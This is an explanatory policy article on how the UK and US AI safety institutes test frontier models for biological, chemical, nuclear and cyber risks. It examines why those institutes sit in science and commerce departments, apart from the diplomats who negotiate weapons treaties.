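# AI safety institutes in science and commerce ministries, and their distance from arms-control delegations

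## Who tests AI models for weapons risks, and who negotiates weapons treaties?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The British and American institutes are the best known. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Among other things, both test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or break into computer systems.

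Foreign ministries, often with defence ministries, send delegations to the meetings where states review the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and debate how to strengthen them. These diplomats and the people who test AI models are worried about the same risks, but they report to different ministers.

### What an institute's test measures

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A pre-deployment evaluation tests such a model's capabilities and safeguards before its public release. AISI reports that the UK and US institutes jointly ran two in late 2024, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. They also test models that are already public.

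Much of this work involves no human subjects. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of tests on more than 30 systems, describes two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with over 280 open-ended questions. People with PhDs or equivalent experience score 38 per cent on the biology set and 48 per cent on the chemistry set. Models overtook the biologists at the beginning of 2024. AISI also asks models to write protocols, or step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, and marks them out of ten. A protocol scoring below five lacks at least one essential component and would not work.

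High scores on such tests do not prove that a model is dangerous, because people without it can still use a search engine. The relevant measure is uplift, the added ability a person gains from an AI model compared with other available sources. Measuring uplift requires human participants and a comparison group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small pilot study in which volunteers who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common but complex laboratory procedure. One group could use o1 and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Any difference in how well the groups did is an estimate of the uplift.

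AISI made the same comparison on a task much closer to weapons, writing a protocol for recreating a virus from scratch (viral recovery). Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with an internet-only group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

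Odds differ from probabilities, so an odds ratio of 4.7 can correspond to very different success rates. If 20 per cent of the internet-only group had succeeded, their odds would be one to four, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54 per cent in the AI group, which is 2.7 times as high. If only 2 per cent had succeeded with the internet, the AI group's rate would be about 9 per cent. The odds ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether most beginners with a chatbot can write the protocol or hardly any can. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the result as "almost five times more likely", which is a different and usually larger claim. An official summarising the finding for a minister or an ambassador could easily do the same.

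The study also measured protocol writing, which is only one step. Somebody with a feasible protocol still needs materials, equipment and enough manual skill to carry it out. AISI checked selected AI-written protocols in a wet laboratory, where people handle liquids and living material. Those checks are evidence that the instructions work, but not that a beginner could follow them. AISI cautions that knowledge alone is far from sufficient to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

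The evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work is mixed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports on a laboratory trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure, success at all three core tasks. There were signs of modest help on individual tasks, such as fewer attempts and earlier completion. Transformer reports an AISI finding from internal studies that novices can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks with AI assistance. These findings can both be true, because novices' success with AI counts as uplift only if novices without it do worse, and a trial that rules out a large effect leaves room for a modest one.

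Reassuring results also go out of date, and the models in the Active Site trial are more than a year old. Testers can also miss some of what a current model can do. AISI found in 2026 that standard evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the capability they measure. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do.

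AISI separately tests safeguards, the measures a company takes so that its model refuses dangerous requests, by trying to get around them. It has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although some are much harder to break than others. Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other for certain kinds of malicious request.

An uplift study can show that a model gives a certain kind of person an advantage on a particular task, but not whether anyone will attempt an attack or how likely an attack would be to succeed. AISI warns readers against treating its results as a forecast. Outsiders cannot easily check those results. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so a diplomat from another country can read the headline number but cannot repeat the test. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* also leaves out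 its work on "dual-use science", which covers scientific skills with both beneficial and harmful applications.

### Where states negotiate

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. Its parties hold a review conference in Geneva at least every five years, and 137 delegations took part in the ninth, in late 2022. According to the UN's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), they agreed to meet for three days each year from 2023 to 2026 and created a Working Group, open to all parties, to recommend measures to strengthen the convention. The Working Group has fifteen days a year, which gives the treaty body eighteen days of formal meetings annually to cover seven topics. AI fits most naturally under one of these, scientific and technological developments relevant to the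 convention.

The BWC Working Group decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no delegation objects to it. According to the automatic UN transcript of a meeting in August 2026, delegates were discussing how to choose the scientists for a proposed advisory body, and one speaker after another accepted wording on geographical representation and gender balance. The United States preferred to leave such wording out. When the Chair asked whether the US delegation could join the consensus, it answered "regrettably, we cannot", and the wording stayed open. At the same meeting, Russia withheld its agreement to several paragraphs until the others settled a different one.

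Even a paragraph that everyone has accepted binds no one until the parties adopt the whole document, as Richard Guthrie explains in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), one of the daily reports he has written on BWC meetings since 2006. This puts pressure on the parties to cut text. At the 2022 Review Conference, they removed many substantive elements to get a final document at all, which Guthrie called "consensus by deletion" in *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023). The Working Group has not finished its report, and its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

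The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention and inspects both weapons destruction and industrial sites. The OPCW says its member states meet for one week a year and hold a review conference every five years. Between these sessions, an Executive Council of 41 elected states makes many of the decisions. The council regularly meets three times a year, according to a 2021 memo by the Washington think tank FDD.

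Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's members should settle matters of substance by consensus as far as possible, but they can vote if they fail. The chair first defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps trying for consensus, after which a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. Orakhelashvili (2020) discusses a decision that gave the OPCW's secretariat the task of identifying those guilty of using chemical weapons. It passed with 82 votes in favour. Russia complained that 111 of the 193 members had not supported it, but the decision stood. The BWC Working Group decides by consensus, so Russia could have blocked the decision there alone.

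The main nuclear agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has 191 parties and a review conference every five years. The most recent conference lasted four weeks in New York and ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It was the third in a row to fail. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the earlier two failures to objections from the United States in 2015 and Russia in 2022, and the latest to a dispute between the United States and Iran. The next conference will be in 2031, whereas UK AISI tested its first 30 or so models in two years.

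### Delegations and briefs

A delegation represents a state at a treaty meeting. An ambassador or a senior foreign-ministry official usually leads it, and the other members may be diplomats, defence officials, lawyers, or scientists serving as advisers. The head of the US delegation to the 2022 Biological Weapons Convention review conference had the title of Special Representative. In a closing statement, which EIN Presswire carried as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, the US government congratulated "Special Representative Ken Ward and his team".

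Many states have little or no team. When the Chair of the BWC Working Group split the August 2026 talks into parallel small groups, some smaller delegations privately told CBW Events that they could not follow every group, because some have only one person available most of the time. A sponsorship programme paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend that session. Some delegations can therefore get scientific advice much more easily than others.

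Delegates negotiate from a brief, the written instructions and background papers for the meeting. A brief generally covers what the government wants, which wording its delegates may accept, and when they must consult the capital before agreeing to anything. These instructions can make the chair's job harder. "No more my capital wants, my delegation wants," the Working Group's Chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told delegates in August 2026, according to the UN transcript. He was asking for flexibility that their briefs may not have allowed. An AI test result can affect what a delegate says only if it is in the brief or an adviser in the room knows about it.

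### AI inside weapons, and AI that helps people make them

Diplomats already spend a good deal of time on AI, mostly on drones and other weapons that could use it to select and attack targets without human control. States discuss these under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a separate treaty with 128 parties that also works by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks and to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Seven countries had wanted to start negotiating a rule book at once.

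The NPT conference touched on AI in much the same sense. An early draft of its outcome document referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, but later drafts dropped that phrase, according to the UN account.

AI that helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons is a different problem from autonomous weapons. It is a general-purpose model that a private company sells or gives away, and anyone might use it, including people with no connection to an army. A rule on human control over targeting would not reduce this risk, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people make such weapons, have little bearing on whether a drone should be allowed to choose its own target.

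AI-assisted weapons-making and autonomous weapons are easy to confuse, partly because the same diplomats deal with both. Meyer, who chairs the BWC Working Group, also spoke for Brazil in the autonomous-weapons talks, where he told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". According to CBW Events, he had opened the Working Group's August session with recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. His remark about the viruses concerned AI-assisted weapons-making, the subject on which the institutes have measurements to offer.

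The institutes have ties to the security side of government. CAISI convenes an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), and UK AISI works with defence scientists. AISI says it shares its findings with the rest of the UK government, the US government and national security partners, among others. That list includes the foreign ministry only by implication, as part of the rest of the UK government. Science and commerce departments run the tests and foreign ministries run the negotiations, so a finding has to pass from one to the other before any delegate can use it.

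## Why were the institutes set up in science and commerce departments?

Britain and the United States announced their institutes within days of each other in the autumn of 2023. Each government built on something it already had, Britain on a recently formed AI team inside DSIT and the United States on NIST. Officials explained why a government should test AI models but said much less about why these departments should do it, so several of the reasons people now give for the choice are guesses. In July 2026 a new British government reversed the choice by abolishing DSIT and moving AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

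### The two founding decisions

The British institute grew out of the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. Computer Weekly reported that the government announced the taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of funding. Part of its purpose was to promote AI. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament described it as a group of experts who would help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI.

When Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth described this in September in the first progress report of the group, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). After eleven weeks, his researchers had over 50 years of combined frontier experience. The Taskforce was part of DSIT, and the department's top civil servant answered for its spending, but Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister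 and the science secretary.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October. The UK government published its plan, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Under the plan, the Taskforce's researchers would form the core of the institute, while policy officials in DSIT would keep the Taskforce's two other jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Ministers therefore separated testing from promotion but left both under one secretary of state.

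The American institute was added to NIST, a much older agency. NIST dates from 1901, keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks and has helped set its encryption standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). It had also published an AI Risk Management Framework in early 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

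MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* attributes the US institute's creation to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. By 2 November, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had promised it would work "in lockstep" with the British institute. Her statement, in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, mentions developing safety standards, building tests for advanced AI and sharing information.

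NIST held its first public workshop for the institute later that month. Oduro (2025) recalls in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that one proposed working group would have put the risk framework into practice. NIST evidently meant the institute to continue work it was already doing. In 2024 NIST added a consortium of about 200 companies, universities and other organisations to advise on measurement standards for AI safety, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

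As of July 2026, Congress had not written the US institute's duties into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. One administration could therefore set it up quickly, and the next could change its duties with a press release.

### What officials said in 2023

British officials mainly argued that testing should be independent of the companies that made the models. Hogarth wanted a "neutral third party" to test models, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". Most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results.

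They also argued that some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's instructions for a nerve agent would work, an examiner has to know the right answer, and governments guard that knowledge closely. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, wrote in a letter to a House of Lords committee that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge and could have legal ramifications for private actors (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). This is a good argument for a government tester, but if anything it favours a defence ministry more than a science department, because a defence ministry already holds some of the secrets.

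Donelan also complained that companies' own safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency". This is a measurement problem, and measurement is the obvious reason to house the American institute at NIST. Raimondo's remarks about standards and testing support the same reasoning. Chris Fall, the director of CAISI, gave the plainest American statement of it in May 2026, when he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

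Both institutes needed access to companies' models but could not compel it. The leading British and American developers had promised the Taskforce priority access to their models, and the UK government said it would seek the same for the institute. It added that the institute could act as a trusted intermediary between rival firms, since competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what they can tell each other. In the United States, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new institute, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Voluntary access can be quite extensive, as developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

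Ministers in London said the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies risk less by giving an unreleased model to a body that cannot block it, so this limit probably helped the institute get access, although the government did not say so in its founding paper. NIST is not a regulator either, which may have been part of its appeal in Washington, but this is an inference from NIST's status.

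Hogarth's second progress report, which Computer Weekly covered in October 2023, described persuading leading researchers to join the government as the hardest part of the job. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he and his colleagues wrote. The appeal to mission seems to have worked. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* counted over 30 technical researchers after nearly a year, and *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) put the number of technical experts at over a hundred by October 2026. But the mission would have been the same in another ministry. Researchers might plausibly have been slower to join a defence department, but Hogarth did not claim this.

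Speed was another reason, at least in London. Hogarth published his first report eight weeks before the summit, and one section was headed "Moving fast matters". His director, Ollie Ilott, had come straight from the prime minister's private office. Starting a new agency would have taken longer than expanding a team already at work. The same reasoning applies to NIST, though this is again an inference.

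### Did anyone want distance from the military?

The British record gives little support to the idea that governments chose civilian departments to keep the institutes away from the armed forces. The Taskforce's first advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. The UK government said in its founding paper that the institute would draw on the expertise of the defence and national security community. Hogarth praised Ilott for his "General Groves" energy, after the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project.

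Funding is another possible explanation. The government promised to fund the institute until 2030 from its research and development budget, and DSIT was the science department. Neither the founding paper nor Donelan's letter gives a reason for choosing DSIT over the Home Office or the Ministry of Defence. AISI later said it exists because technical expertise about AI has to be available "in the heart of government", which would justify placing it in any of several departments. The simplest explanation is that the Taskforce was already in DSIT, had the prime minister's support and was hiring well, so nobody had much reason to move it.

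### The new names of 2025

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an AI summit in Paris, science secretary Peter Kyle renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would focus on, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and work more closely with defence scientists.

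The AI Security Institute's published remit had become narrower since 2023, whether or not its researchers' daily work had changed. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, and the Lords version of the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) repeats that statement. He was only partly right about the priorities. Dangerous capabilities came first on the institute's list in 2023, but the second of its four priorities for early evaluations was societal impacts, including biased outputs and effects on democracy. The launch announcement had also promised to explore "social harms like bias and misinformation". Kyle said that other parts of his department dealt with bias.

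The American change followed on 3 June. A few days earlier the planned name still included "safety", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick chose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He nevertheless gave the centre a good deal of national-security work. It was to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models.

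Both announcements therefore put security first and moved the institutes' stated work closer to the subjects of the weapons treaties, but neither changed the minister in charge. Kyle's institute stayed in DSIT, and Lutnick said CAISI would stay within NIST.

People disagreed about how much had changed in Washington. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, thought the institute's core mission continued under another name. Oduro thought CAISI had abandoned the earlier aim of working with academics and civil society. She also thought the turn towards security had begun before the Trump administration. At the November 2023 workshop, she had asked NIST to address bias and discrimination in every working group. NIST did not, and the proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security.

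The centre has since changed its name again. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which is probably the reason for the change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's duties in almost the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI".

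### Promoting an industry and assessing its risks

The US Commerce Department's mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Some members of Congress worry that this could conflict with CAISI's job of ensuring safety, and Transformer reports that they have discussed putting CAISI in another department. The worry is that officials who want an industry to grow will be lenient with it, perhaps by softening a finding or publishing it late.

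Lutnick's 2025 announcement gives critics ample evidence of a conflict of interest. He made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. The same small office was to look for dangers in American models and defend their makers abroad. The British conflict was milder, because different DSIT units handled testing and promotion. Even so, the press release that announced AISI's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. DSIT's Sovereign AI unit had negotiated the agreement to help the economy grow.

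Defenders reply that safety helps an industry. Donelan argued in 2023 that safer AI would make wider adoption possible, and the UK government said in 2025 that the institute would raise public confidence and so increase uptake. This argument is persuasive for faults that customers notice, such as a model that makes things up, but weaker for weapons risks. The victims of an engineered virus need not be customers of the company whose model helped to make it, and the company's sales might not fall before the attack.

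The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* makes a more practical case for Commerce. The department is already central to the administration's plans for AI standards, export controls and reliable systems, so the federation wants it to sponsor a new laboratory with more technical capacity.

There is little evidence that a growth department produces lenient tests. Anthropic's published account of its Mythos and Fable models lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found, more than a year after the company's agreement with DSIT, but none from CAISI. Both institutes were then in departments with economic aims, so the difference must have other causes. Money is an obvious candidate, since AISI's budget is roughly six to eight times CAISI's, depending on whether a loan to the American centre is counted.

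Much of the political interference in CAISI came from above the Commerce Department, so a tester in another department would have faced the same officials. The White House removed a new director after four days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. When Commerce blocked access to Mythos and Fable, the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

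By the autumn of 2026 both institutes were moving towards the centre of government. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the White House planned to bring in three senior officials from the American centre, blaming coordination problems with Commerce. Critics told the Associated Press that this could politicise the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it prominence and money.

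The Institute for Government criticised the abolition of the UK's DSIT, but observed that the department had at first struggled to exert influence across government. The Cabinet Office has more influence, but it also has a stake in AI's success. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* makes it responsible for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI, as well as for the institute. It also shares oversight of a £500 million fund that invests in British AI companies, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*.

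## What national-security work has the US institute been given, and who coordinates it?

In October 2024 President Biden made the US institute the government's lead tester for cyber, biological and chemical risks and told other agencies to send it their results. President Trump rescinded that order in June 2026. CAISI still tests models, but its duties now rest mainly on instructions from the commerce secretary and on a non-binding policy plan. Neither president's published orders gave the State Department, the American foreign ministry, a role in the testing.

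### How Biden divided the testing

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an order Biden sent to the heads of departments and agencies on 24 October, divided the testing of AI models by subject and by secrecy. Unclassified tests use no secret information, so officials can discuss the results fairly freely, but examiners cannot compare a model's answers with what weapons designers know. Classified tests allow that comparison, but only people with a security clearance can see the details.

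| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | The institute | National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The institute | No lead agency; several to draw up a plan |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | NNSA |
| Models acting on their own | The institute | No agency named |

The NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, already works with the "restricted data" on those weapons that federal law protects. This made it the obvious choice to test AI models for nuclear risks. Biden gave it 120 days to develop the tests, which were to include both automated tests and a way for human experts to probe a model by hand. It was also to arrange the secure transfer of companies' models into government facilities. It had at most 30 days after receiving a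 model to finish an initial evaluation. Where appropriate, it was also to test the model after fine-tuning, or further training, to see what someone able to modify it could get out of it.

Classified biological and chemical testing was much less settled. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to write a roadmap, consulting the Defense Department and "other relevant agencies". Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret the results, and the Energy Department would set up a pilot project with facilities for the tests. *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, the Energy Department's own account, also described the department as coordinating chemical and biological assessments across the government. The institute led unclassified work on the same subject, so two bodies in different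 departments could each claim to coordinate it.

The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the evaluations for the development of an offensive capability. A government that secretly tests whether AI can help design a pathogen may look to outsiders as if it is designing one, and the BWC has no inspectors to settle an accusation. American diplomats would have to answer such an accusation in Geneva, but Biden did not name the State Department among the roadmap's authors, so it could take part only as one of the "other relevant agencies".

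Biden also left some testing out of the institute's remit. The armed forces and intelligence agencies had to do their own evaluations of AI systems they wanted to use. The institute focused on what other people might do with commercial models.

### Where the results were supposed to go

The memorandum set the institute a first target of testing at least two frontier models within 180 days, before their release and with the companies' consent. Its staff would share their findings with the developers, the president's national security adviser and "interagency counterparts as appropriate". If they or another agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* quotes an unnamed official who called the institute the "primary port of call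 for U.S. AI developers".

Every agency that ran or funded AI safety tests also had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute would send the president at least one report a year, through the national security adviser. Each report had to summarise the findings, state whether any fixes were needed and how well they had worked, and assess whether the test methods were good enough. The Energy Department owed the president a similar annual report on nuclear and radiological risks, through the same adviser.

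On paper this was a good system, because the institute would know what other agencies had found, and one White House official would see both the nuclear reports and the rest. Biden could easily have added the State Department to the list of recipients, but under the wording he chose, State could receive a finding only if somebody thought it "appropriate" to send one.

Under the memorandum, State was also to help attract foreign AI experts to the United States, encourage investment in strategic AI technologies and improve its own staff's knowledge of AI. It had 120 days to write a strategy on international norms for governing AI, according to The Decoder's list of the memorandum's deadlines. That strategy could well mention weapons, but State could write it without seeing any test results.

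Officials in the next administration inherited nearly all of this work. The 120-day deadlines fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office, and the institute's first annual report was not due until that July.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The institute announced the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024, less than a month after the memorandum. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute would chair it, and the founding members came from four other departments:

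- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect power grids, banks and other essential systems
- the National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency in the health department

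The taskforce covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members jointly develop tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, in which people attack a system or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses. The arrangement makes sense because no single agency has all the necessary skills. The institute's staff know how to get the best performance out of a model and score it, but they need a weapons laboratory to tell them whether an answer is dangerous.

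The State Department was not a founding member. NIST expected the membership to grow, and in May 2026 it updated the announcement to say that participants now came from more than ten agencies, without naming the new ones. Just over five weeks earlier, the "current members" listed in NIST's slides for an outside advisory committee were essentially the founding ones: CAISI, Homeland Security with CISA, Energy, Defense, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health (NIST, 2026).

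The two counts are hard to reconcile. Several agencies may have joined in the spring of 2026, or the slides may have shown only the main members. The State Department could be among the newcomers, but neither of NIST's lists includes it, and nobody has announced that it joined. Its membership would have been worth announcing, since the body has almost no diplomatic involvement.

State might still receive findings without being a member. According to the slides, one of the taskforce's three goals is to distribute findings to "key partners" in the national-security community for use in their own work. Diplomats who negotiate on biological weapons would fit that description reasonably well. But an outside recipient doesn't help choose what the taskforce tests, and gets only what the members decide to send. If a delegation wanted to know whether AI makes a certain class of pathogen easier to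 produce, for instance, someone would first have to ask the testers to look into it.

### The seventeen taskings

Trump's administration kept the taskforce and renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. On 23 July, the administration released America's AI Action Plan, which recommends more than 90 policies. CAISI counts seventeen tasks for itself in the plan, according to NIST's December 2025 recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. They cover security research, national-security evaluations, analysis of global competition in AI, measurement science, coordination between agencies and voluntary standards.

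The CAISI task closest to the subject of the weapons treaties is to "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations". CAISI does this for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Its biological work includes testing how well AI can predict the structure of biological molecules and design new ones, which is a different skill from explaining a laboratory procedure to a beginner. Other tasks have more to do with rivalry with China. For example, CAISI evaluates Chinese models and has reported on how far DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

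The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants more funding for CAISI, points out that the plan uses "should" rather than "shall" for what agencies are to do. Agencies can therefore ignore it without breaking any rule. Biden's memorandum used "shall" almost throughout, although a later president can cancel such orders.

CAISI does have an international role. A March 2026 slide by its chief of staff listed five focus areas, including to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". The others were to spread AI through the American economy, track competition with China, support secure deployment and protect American AI from adversaries. NIST described the chemical and biological evaluations elsewhere in the same presentation, so CAISI had not dropped them. But the international work its officials described was helping American companies abroad,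 which would not bring them into contact with a delegation to the BWC.

### The agreements with companies

CAISI needs models to test for all of this work. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which built on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated to fit the new administration's instructions. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models. Several of these evaluations may have been of the same model.

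The agreements cover tests before and after release, including in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Under Biden, the institute ran the unclassified tests while other agencies built classified ones. The new terms make it easier to bring together a company's model, CAISI's methods and the government's classified information. This should produce better answers about weapons, but fewer people will be able to read them.

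Commercial confidentiality can also restrict the sharing of a finding. According to NIST's slides, CAISI's memoranda of understanding with AI companies and other partners provide privileged access to models, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the usual terms of service so that testers may try to break the safeguards. A company might be reluctant to let CAISI look for flaws in an unreleased model if a diplomat could cite the results in a speech. A test result may therefore need clearance for both state and company secrets before it can reach a treaty meeting.

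Transformer reports that later in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the agreements and gave no explanation. This made it hard to confirm even that the agreements existed.

### Trump's replacement for the memorandum

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum in June 2026, in one sentence of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Biden had addressed his memorandum to the commerce secretary, among many others. Trump addressed his to the secretaries of state, the treasury, war (his administration's title for the defence secretary), energy and homeland security, and to various security officials, but not to the commerce secretary. Trump's memorandum does not mention CAISI.

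This is less of a snub than it may seem, because Trump's memorandum is mostly about a different problem, the armed forces' and intelligence agencies' own use of AI. They are to buy the best models quickly, from more than one supplier, and ensure that no company can switch off a system on which soldiers depend. Biden had never asked the institute to evaluate AI for that use.

Trump also cancelled the parts of Biden's order that did concern CAISI, and the new text has nothing equivalent. The president no longer instructs agencies to send their results to CAISI within 30 days, or CAISI to report to him every year. The division of biological, chemical and nuclear testing among agencies has also lost its presidential backing. Officials may have kept to these arrangements out of habit or by agreement, and a classified annex, due within 90 days, may deal with some of them.

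Trump gave the director of national intelligence, and the defence secretary acting through the head of the NSA, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. They were to send the methods to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House. The methods appear to be meant largely for systems the government uses. CAISI specialises in measurement, yet it has no stated role in writing or reviewing them.

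The director of national intelligence is to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, and the secretary of state has the new task of writing a strategy for working with allies and sharing the findings with them. These instructions send technical findings on AI to diplomats, but they cover only intelligence about other countries' systems. White House officials wrote no similar instruction for evidence that a model, American or foreign, could help someone to make a biological weapon.

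### The response to Claude Mythos

The arrangement's first serious test came in spring 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that could carry out large cyber-attacks with little human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities. IFP argues that the government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hurriedly set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an improvised meeting. CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after the release.

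CISA had been on the TRAINS Taskforce from the beginning, but membership had not given it access to the model it most needed to examine. TRAINS was also well over a year old when the White House decided to create another interagency group on the same kind of risk. If the State Department joined TRAINS, it could not count on prompt access to models or findings either.

In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked access to Mythos and a related model, Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on its technical capabilities. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome and describes a struggle between the president's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. CAISI played a similarly minor role when the administration delayed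 and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

According to Transformer, Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos. They included the National Cyber Director, the treasury and commerce secretaries, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls. The other three were White House staff, and nobody on the list came from the State Department. Fall was not on the list, but he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

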